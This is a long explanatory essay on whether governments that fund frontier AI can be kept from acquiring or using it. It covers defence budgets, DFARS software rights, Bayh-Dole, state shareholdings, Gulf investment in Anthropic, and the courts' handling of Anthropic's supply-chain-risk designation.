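# Can a state that funds advanced AI be kept from acquiring or using it?

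## How states pay for AI, and why that might make them hard to restrain

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI), lend to companies that build it, own shares in some of them and sponsor AI research. Part of this money reaches frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of these governments face attempts to restrain them. A company may object to how its own country's military plans to use a model, and a state may want to keep a rival from having comparable systems at all. Whether anyone can restrain a government that has helped pay for the technology depends partly on law and partly on power.

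Whether a state that funds advanced AI can be kept from acquiring or using it depends on the state's relationship to the developer. A developer's home government, such as the US government for Anthropic and OpenAI, pays mainly as a customer and also writes the laws the company works under. A foreign investor state, such as the United Arab Emirates, provides capital but has no legal authority over the company. A rival state, which the developer's government treats as a strategic competitor, may fund joint research by scientists from both countries while building its own systems. The same state can fit more than one of these categories. China is a rival state for an American laboratory and the home government for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

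### The channels and the sums

The simplest way for a state to pay for AI is procurement, in which it buys a service and the company stays independent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about its AI, cites awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The US Department of War (previously the Department of Defense) wants to spend far more. It requested $58.5 billion for AI and for a programme that links the command systems of the armed services, about 4% of its total request of $1.45 trillion, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. About $6.8 billion of this would go towards integrating commercial AI and the department's own AI into military platforms and everyday work, and $46.0 billion would go to what the department calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal".

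The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) criticises the department for buying its graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, piecemeal and in disconnected clusters. It calls for government-owned computing centres at home and abroad, including a core for training and portable units for the field, alongside some facilities that contractors own and run. Owning computing centres would make the department less dependent on AI companies, which can cut off a customer that rents everything. To run an existing model, the department would need only the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and it could in principle train a model itself.

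The department has requested this money but does not have it. The $46.0 billion is part of a $350 billion block that depends on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. House appropriators called that plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and their Senate counterparts moved nearly $69 billion of the block into the ordinary defence bill, including money for missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. With a shutdown deadline of 11 December 2026 approaching, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the reconciliation bill as apparently at a dead end. Unless Congress finds the $46.0 billion elsewhere, at most $12.5 billion of the AI and command request remains.

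The same block includes subsidy and equity. The Department of War asked for $20 billion to support lending by its Office of Strategic Capital, which is authorised to lend up to $200 billion to companies and projects that matter to defence. It also asked for $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would make long-term investments in AI hardware, among many other things. Neither sum is for AI alone, and both depend on the same stalled bill.

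The Chinese state has gone further with equity. It founded a National AI Industry Investment Fund on 20 January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion, according to *国家人工智能产业投资基金成立,拓展新产业空间* (Tian, 2025). *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) reports that the industry and finance ministries set up the fund to invest in early-stage projects, using money from the "Big Fund", the state's investment vehicle for semiconductors. States also buy shares abroad. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX, which the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala helped to launch, joined a $65 billion funding round at Anthropic, but does not give the size of MGX's investment.

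Grants pay for research without buying a product. The US request includes $2.2 billion for research and development on AI methods, although a defence ministry usually spends such money through contracts as well as grants. In China, the National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI opened a round of applications in June 2026, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) invites the university's researchers to apply. New York University runs that campus with a Chinese university, so the programme is also a small example of joint research, in which scientists with an American employer can work on the Chinese state's AI agenda. Joint research is the hardest of the channels to price, and in this case the public notice gives no sum and refers applicants to a guide behind a login.

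These amounts are modest beside private investment in the leading American AI companies. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, more than the US defence department requested for AI and command systems in a year and almost eight times the capital of China's national AI fund. Semafor put the company's compute spending at no less than $1.25 billion a month, so an award of $200 million would cover about five days. A government that pays so small a share of a company's costs has little leverage over it if all it can do is stop paying.

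In China, the state's share of the money is larger and private rounds are smaller. DeepSeek's first outside round came to about 50 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026), so the national fund could have paid for all of it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in a later, larger round. Company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, as investors.

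Government-linked investors have also become more common across China's AI industry. PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year involving them before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Foreign investors' share of the value of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, writes that Beijing committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months. Some of that money may not have been spent yet, and the deal counts don't measure how much the state invested. The national fund's entire capital is also only about 5% of the size of China's AI industry, which a research institute under the industry ministry put at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according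 to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Still, a Chinese developer that loses the state's goodwill loses a major source of capital, which is not true of American developers at present.

### Acquisition, use and the meanings of "prevent"

Acquisition means gaining the ability to run an AI system by licensing, buying, stealing or building one. Use is what the holder then does with it. Denial stops or delays acquisition by blocking access to chips, weights, know-how or a service. Use restrictions limit what someone who already has the system may do with it. They can be written into a contract or a statute, or the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests.

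A developer's own government can usually buy the AI that is on the market, so disputes with it are mostly about the terms of use, as in the one between Anthropic and the US government. Once a rival state has a model's weights and enough compute to run them, outsiders have no easy way to police what it does, so those who want to restrain it concentrate on preventing acquisition. A state that invests in a developer falls between these two cases, because a shareholding does not in itself give it the weights, and it will probably need a licence with terms attached to run the model.

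"Prevent" is also ambiguous. It can mean stopping a state from acquiring or using advanced AI for good, delaying it, or making the AI so difficult or expensive to get that the state gets less of it or decides against it. People who say that prevention is impossible often mean only the first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), says that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missile technology moderately, and that they tried to control cryptography and failed. Governments stopped none of the three for good, but most states went without nuclear weapons for decades, so it would be odd to call both the nuclear and the cryptographic records failures.

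Legal restraints can also discourage or delay a state's use of AI, even if they can't prevent it. A law that lets courts punish unlawful uses of AI may not stop the first one, but it can discourage the next. A contract term may delay a use only until the government renegotiates it.

### The sceptical argument

The argument that nobody can restrain a state that funds AI combines claims from several sources. The version below is a reconstruction, and none of the writers cited here defends all of it.

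1. Paying for AI brings a right to the technology, or the leverage to get it.
2. A developer cannot hold out against a government that pays it.
3. The law does not bind the state that makes it.
4. A funder that meets a refusal gets the technology another way.
5. Rivalry gives states reason to break any agreement, and nobody stands above them to enforce one.

The sceptic concludes that no one can keep a funder state from acquiring advanced AI or from using it as it likes.

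Only the claim about payment depends entirely on the money. It combines two ideas, rights and leverage, and a state can have one without the other. The wording of a contract, grant or share agreement determines the state's rights, so a small payment can secure extensive ones. Its leverage depends on how much the developer needs the money. The sums above suggest that this leverage is weak over the richest American companies and considerably stronger in China.

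A government can also put pressure on an AI developer without funding it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines a few officials visiting each leading laboratory and politely asking to follow its progress unofficially, with the prospect of legal trouble in the background. In the essay's view, existing US laws on exports, classified information and defence production would be enough for this. The essay is weak evidence about the law, because its author disclaims expertise in law and government and takes the list of usable statutes largely from chatbots' answers. The mechanism is still plausible, and a government could use it on a company whose customer it had never been. If developers do give way, the reason may be that the government is sovereign over them, and its role as a funder may add little.

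The premise about law also does not depend on funding, since a legislature can change a statute whether or not the state has spent anything on AI. The premise treats the state as a single actor, but one branch can hold up what another wants to acquire. For example, the US executive asked for $46.0 billion that Congress has so far not provided, although their dispute is over budget procedure and not over restraining military AI.

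The claim that a funder can go elsewhere is most plausible when the funder already has the means to do so. It may turn to another developer, steal the weights or build its own system, and the Pentagon's planned computing centres and China's national fund both make building easier. Even the forum author, who expects governments to gain control of AGI projects within their own borders, thinks it is much harder to stop software and techniques from spreading across them.

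Scholars of international relations have developed the reasoning behind the claim about agreements most fully. In their terms, a commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because the state making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop that state from doing so. Patell and Guest apply this to a United States that might one day hold AI powerful enough to give it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way against every other state. The first difficulty they identify is a shift of power. A promise the US makes today has to hold after AI has made it far stronger, when a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial, so an aggressive government could pretend to accept limits and break its word later. The second is a shift of intentions. Officials come and go and their aims change, so even a sincere promise tells an adversary little about who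 will be in office once the US has that power.

Their conclusion is milder than the sceptic's. They find that credible restraint is hardest when it is certain that the US alone will obtain such power, but even then it may be achievable with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If adversaries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the US would abuse it, less reassurance may be enough. They also report that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival may therefore respond to a private laboratory as though it were a government project, however much or little of its funding comes from the government.

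The premises do not bear equally on every funder:

| Premise | Developer's own government | Foreign investor state | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment brings a right or leverage | Applies, through contracts and grants | Applies, through shares | Applies weakly, through shared research |
| The developer cannot hold out | Applies most strongly | Applies only as far as the company needs the capital | Does not apply to foreign developers |
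| The law does not bind its maker | Applies | Applies only on the investor's own territory | Applies only on the rival's own territory |
| A funder finds another way | Applies if another company or a state project can supply the system | Applies | Applies most strongly |
| Rivalry breaks agreements | Applies to its promises to other states | Applies to its promises not to pass technology on | Applies most strongly |

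An argument that one state funder can be restrained may therefore not apply to the others. Proof that American courts can bind the Pentagon would not show whether China can get chips, and even a perfect export control on China would not limit how the Pentagon uses a model it has licensed.

Even if all five premises are true of some state, they don't establish how soon it could acquire or use the technology. A funder that gets the technology another way may get it next month or in ten years, and may pay twice as much for a worse system. A state with reason to break an agreement may keep it until breaking it becomes worthwhile. A developer that eventually gives in may hold out for a year first, and a legislature that can rewrite a law still needs the votes to do so. Payment comes closest to ruling out delay if it brings a right to immediate delivery, but that right doesn't determine what the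 buyer may do with the system.

Even at its strongest, the argument rules out only lasting prevention. It may still be possible to delay a state and raise its costs. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary need not believe American restraint will last for ever, only until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the adversary has caught up. Denial need not be permanent to be useful either. A two-year delay is worth a great deal if defences or an agreement can be ready by then, but very little if nobody uses the time.

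## What paying for AI entitles a state to

The sceptic's first premise is that paying for AI brings either a legal right to it or the leverage to get it. Money can also buy a vote in the company that develops the AI, but voting rights are separate from a licence to use it. A defence ministry can have a broad licence to software without owning shares in its maker, and a shareholder may have no licence.

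### Rights in software

The US defence department's rights in software it has paid for depend first on whether the software is commercial. If it isn't, the rights depend on who paid to develop it. Both rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the federal government's general purchasing rules.

Under the standard DFARS clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), software is commercial if people develop or regularly use it for non-governmental purposes and its maker has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It also qualifies if it will be on sale in time for delivery under the contract. A company's ordinary chatbot and the paid interface to its models easily fit this definition. A version with minor changes for government networks probably fits too.

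The department normally buys commercial software on the seller's usual terms, however much it spends. SamSearch's *Commercial computer software*, a summary of the equivalent rule for federal agencies, gives exceptions for licences that conflict with federal law or don't meet the government's needs. Officials can negotiate for wider or narrower rights, and they must ensure the contract overrides the seller's terms. A developer whose ordinary terms forbid some uses of its model can therefore offer the department the same terms, and the department can negotiate or buy from someone else.

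With software that is not commercial, the source of the money matters a great deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government rights* (2014) lists three standard licences, which the DFARS clause ties to funding:

- **Unlimited rights** apply if the government paid for all of the development. It may use, change, copy and publish the software for any purpose, and let anyone else do so.
- **Government purpose rights** apply if public and private money both went into the development. The government may do the same things for any activity to which it is a party, which includes giving the code to the developer's competitor for a government contract or passing it to an allied state. It may not exploit the software commercially. These rights normally become unlimited five years after the parties sign the contract.
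- **Restricted rights** apply if the developer paid for everything. The government may run the software and make limited copies, but it generally can't hand the code to another company to develop further.

Under the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, restricted rights let the government use a program on only one computer at a time, unless the contract allowed more. A 2023 rule added permission to make a reasonable number of copies for other authorised purposes. Although restricted rights limit copying and sharing, none of the three licences limits the missions for which the department itself may use the software. A developer that wants to rule out use in autonomous weapons has to negotiate a special licence or sell a commercial product whose terms forbid it.

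Suppose a company spends $50 million developing a system for planning military logistics. It pays $40 million itself and charges $10 million directly to a defence contract. If the software is not commercial and the public money went into all parts of it, the department gets government purpose rights in the whole system for a fifth of the cost. It would have got the same rights if it had paid only $1 million, because the rule applies to any mix of private and public funding.

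Suppose instead that the company pays the full $50 million and sells the finished system to shipping firms, and the department buys $10 million worth of licences. The department has spent the same amount on the same software, but it gets only what the commercial licence allows, usually access for a set number of users and no source code. Spending $50 million on licences would cover more users, but it wouldn't give the department broader rights unless it negotiated them.

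The result changes again if the public money paid for a part of the software that officials can separate from the rest. Officials determine who funded each part, down to what the Code of Federal Regulations calls the "lowest practicable segregable portion", such as a subroutine that performs one function. The department might then get unlimited rights in the one module that the $10 million paid for and restricted rights in everything else.

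| How the department spends its money | Rights it gets | Can it give the code to the developer's competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million spread through the development, with $40 million of private money | Government purpose rights, normally unlimited after five years | Yes, at first only for government work |
| $10 million on one separable module, with $40 million of private money on the rest | Unlimited in the module, restricted in the rest | Generally only the module |
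| $50 million for all of the development | Unlimited | Yes, for any purpose |
| $10 million on licences for a commercial product | The seller's usual licence | Only if the licence allows it |

Funding development can therefore bring much wider rights than buying the finished system, which supports part of the sceptic's premise. But if the jointly funded system was on public sale by the time of delivery, the company could argue that it was commercial and that its usual licence should apply. The department would need to have settled the point in the contract.

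A licence is also of little use without a copy of the software. To get one, the department has to require delivery in the contract or reserve the right to order it later. An AI company that sells access to a model on its own servers keeps the weights, so the department could not run the model elsewhere even if its contract placed no limit on use.

It is also unclear how rules written for program code apply to weights. DFARS treats software and databases differently, and a lawyer could describe a file of learned numbers as either. Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt an existing model to a task, makes it hard to separate what public and private money paid for, because it may change every weight slightly. If the government pays to fine-tune a privately developed model, it could claim government purpose rights in the whole adapted model, while the company would answer that public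 money paid only for the changes. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a separate file, which would help the company's case.

The department can also avoid the standard clauses. It made OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 through an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract to which DFARS does not automatically apply. The parties to such an agreement negotiate their own intellectual property terms. Even where the standard clauses did apply, they would give the department the weakest of the rights described above, because the leading American models are mostly privately funded commercial products.

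### Patents

Federal grants for AI research mostly go to universities, where the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs patents. Under the Act, a university or small firm may keep the patent on an invention it conceives or first makes work with federal research money. Later presidential orders extended the policy to large companies. In return, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world or to have others use it on its behalf. A university that objected to military use of its invention could not use the patent to stop the Pentagon or contractors working for the Pentagon.

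Federal funding does not transfer ownership of an invention, however. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a federally funded Stanford researcher had signed his rights in future inventions over to a biotechnology company. Stanford argued that the Bayh-Dole Act gave it the invention anyway. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an invention belongs first to its inventor and the Act doesn't change that.

The Act also contains "march-in" rights, which let the funding agency make the patent owner license the invention to someone else. The agency can do this if the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if the owner is failing to meet public-use requirements in federal regulations, or if the owner has broken the Act's rules on manufacturing in the United States. National defence is not a separate ground, though the government's own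 licence already covers defence use. Up to 2025 no agency had used these rights to compel a licence, despite repeated petitions over medicine prices.

Another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, gives the US government a stronger power, whether or not it has paid for the research. A patent owner whose invention the government uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent.

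The statute has a similar rule for copyright, and a dispute over the US Navy's use of 3D graphics software shows how small the compensation can be. The Navy installed a program by the German company Bitmanagement on hundreds of thousands of computers and broke its agreement to control the number of simultaneous users. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright. Bitmanagement asked for about $86 million, but the Court of Federal Claims awarded roughly $154,000, based on what the two sides would probably have agreed to for the Navy's actual use. The appeals court upheld the award in 2025.

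If the government already had a model's weights on its own computers, section 1498 could make it harder for the developer to stop it from using them. The developer might be limited to damages for patent or copyright infringement, though it could still have contract or trade secret claims. Neither section 1498 nor Bayh-Dole helps the government get weights that are on the developer's servers. Bayh-Dole provides a patent licence, which covers a method but not the data, computing power or unpublished know-how needed to train a frontier model with it. Section 1498 is the strongest of these powers, but the US government has it whether or not it funds AI, and a foreign investor cannot invoke it.

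### Votes

The US government has taken stakes in far more private companies than it had a few years ago. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the policy. The count overstates what the government holds, because 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced when the Cato Institute broke them down. Another 15 had closed, and four had closed in part. Even a closed deal may have given the government only a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later.

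Intel accounts for most of the money. In August 2025 the government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker, days after President Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. Much of this was grant money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, so the government turned a subsidy into shares. The government got very little control in return. According to Intel's announcement, it has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

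The U.S. government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets it veto some corporate decisions. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel take over U.S. Steel. The government therefore has more formal control over U.S. Steel, in which it invested nothing, than over a company for which it committed billions.

Neither company develops frontier AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia doesn't either. Trump has considered taking a stake in Nvidia, according to a Semafor report cited by CBS News. He told CNBC in November 2026 that he would have "loved" to do so but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. Shares in chipmakers could help a government secure computing power, but they give it no claim on any model's weights.

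An American government stake in the AI developers themselves has only been discussed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, says the Financial Times reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. If the companies gave the shares away, the state would own part of them without having funded them. It could not direct a company with 5% of the ordinary votes, but a golden share of the same size might let it block decisions.

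Congress may not know what rights the existing stakes carry. The Cato Institute notes that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to hand over the unredacted terms of its past debt and equity investments within 30 days of enactment. Another section would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

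China uses small shareholdings more systematically. Through "special management shares", a state-backed investor typically takes about 1% of an internet company's main domestic subsidiary and gets rights that an ordinary 1% holder would not have. In 2020 an entity linked to the Chinese internet regulator bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, for about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million). The stake let it appoint one of three directors and veto certain content decisions. A similar entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and also filled one of its three board seats.

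The Chinese state paid almost nothing for these rights by the standards of either company. It could get them because both companies need its permission to operate in China, so the rights are better evidence of a government's power over domestic firms than of what money can buy. The known cases also mostly concern what people can read and watch, and a veto over content doesn't entitle the state to a model. State-owned carriers have invested in DeepSeek, but that alone does not show whether any state investor has special voting rights there.

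### Gulf money and its leverage

The Gulf states can't use Chinese or American methods on an American AI company, because they don't license it or write its laws. They do have capital, and whether that would give them leverage was an open question inside Anthropic in July 2025. The company had refused Saudi money the year before on national security grounds. But that July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a message to staff, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

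Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it, as quoted in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He accepted that the money would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

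Amodei wanted to limit the risk by taking only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment". He distinguished this from building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he thought could give authoritarian governments control of a dangerous part of the AI supply chain. He also conceded that a company hoping for money in future rounds might find it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing any that came.

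Critics focused on Anthropic's apparent hypocrisy. The Decoder compared the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the decision a major reversal. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, repeated the criticism after Anthropic published a policy paper that urged democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. These criticisms show that Anthropic relaxed its funding policy because it wanted the money, which is some evidence that investors have leverage. They don't show that an investor got a model or changed how Anthropic restricts the use of its models.

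The Gulf investors have since spread their money across competing developers. Semafor reported in June 2026 that Abu Dhabi's MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, had invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, had invested in xAI. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs MGX, so the firm is not an ordinary private investor. But MGX raised its $49 billion fund partly from institutions and private investors in Asia, Europe and North America, according to NDTV.

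MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. It bought more of Anthropic when the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion by that day's close.

MGX's gain of $20 billion gives a rough minimum for the size of its holding. According to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, the offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The closing price of $97.17 therefore implies a value of nearly $1.8 trillion. The gain is about 1.1% of that, and the holding must be larger because it also includes what MGX paid.

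Even a much bigger stake would bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a single share that gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. A fund with 2% of the Class A shares would therefore have about 1% of the vote, and the founders could outvote all other shareholders combined.

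Outside shareholders could not take over Anthropic's board either. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. A class of non-voting shares is mainly for strategic business partners. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Amazon receive these shares. No share class is reserved for sovereign investors or gives them a right to appoint a director, but the description of the classes does not specify which class each Gulf fund holds.

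The founders' control can lapse. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. Ordinary shareholders would then have more say over the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose.

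Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove its directors, so MGX cannot gain a board seat there by voting its shares either. xAI merged into SpaceX, which has since gone public, and xAI's investors are now subject to SpaceX's rules. Private agreements with any of these developers could still give an investor information or early access to models, and shareholding figures would not show this.

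US law gives foreign investors a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks, can review even a minority stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. A purely financial investment is easier to get past the committee, but the investor gives up much of the access and influence that would help it acquire the technology.

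The Gulf states have less financial leverage over Anthropic now than Amodei feared in 2025. By mid-2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, thezvi notes. Its listing raised about $81.3 billion more. MGX plans to invest about $10 billion a year across all its companies, so if it stopped investing in Anthropic, the effect would be small at first. It could also sell its shares, but that would take no cash out of Anthropic. This could change because of Anthropic's compute commitments, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. The company may one day need every large investor it can find to meet them.

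An investor can also provide help that is harder to replace than money. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. It has also helped with the company's AI infrastructure, introduced its managers to business leaders and assisted its expansion abroad, according to Chong. MGX owns data centres and is developing a computing campus in France with the AI company Mistral, which will get priority access to it. A developer that relies on an investor's computing capacity has more to lose from a dispute with that investor than one that has only taken its money.

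Gulf states that have obtained wide access to American models have negotiated for it separately from their investments. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to help build a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, one of the founders of MGX, and to make ChatGPT available across the UAE. In November 2025 xAI announced a data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain and plans to deploy its Grok models throughout the kingdom. The Gulf partners could offer sites, energy and a national market as well as capital, and their shareholdings may have helped them secure these deals. But the deals provide the models as a service, so the states still depend on the developers to keep them running.

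## When a developer refuses a government's terms

The sceptic's second premise is that a developer cannot hold out against a government that pays it. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is the best test of this so far, because the company refused a term that the department insisted on, and both sides then had to explain themselves in court. Anthropic has held out, but it is much less clear that its refusal kept the department from doing anything with AI.

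### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 national security customers began using Claude Gov, a version made for them, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack without a human decision.

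In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform run by the department. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI.

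Amodei exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, from December to early March. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A disagreement over a real operation added to the tension. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

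Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered government work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. The department would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

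Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving heavy users such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which, as worded, covered work unrelated to defence. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

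Hegseth then signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, but they thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than forcing the military to keep an "unwanted vendor" during an active conflict. After the ruling, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could not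 work on defence contracts but could still sell to other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for customers other than the Pentagon.

### Two statutes and two results

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August 2026. A panel of the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, also called *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

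| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
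| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because the department gave prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans fall | The exclusion from defence work stands |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. Judge Lin read its definition as covering hidden acts such as malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them over months, and she did not think a supplier becomes an adversary by insisting on a contract term. The department had also skipped steps that the statute and its own regulations require. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating with the company. The record contained no evidence that anyone had considered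 a milder measure, such as ending the contract in the ordinary way.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has broader wording. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he held that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

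The two courts were therefore applying different words, and each could be right about its own statute. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate change to how a product works, as the majority reads it, then sabotage and malicious functions are already forms of manipulation, and Congress had little reason to list them. Courts often avoid this redundancy by reading a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, which would bring back the requirement of hostility. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it had written "an adversary" in a similar law.

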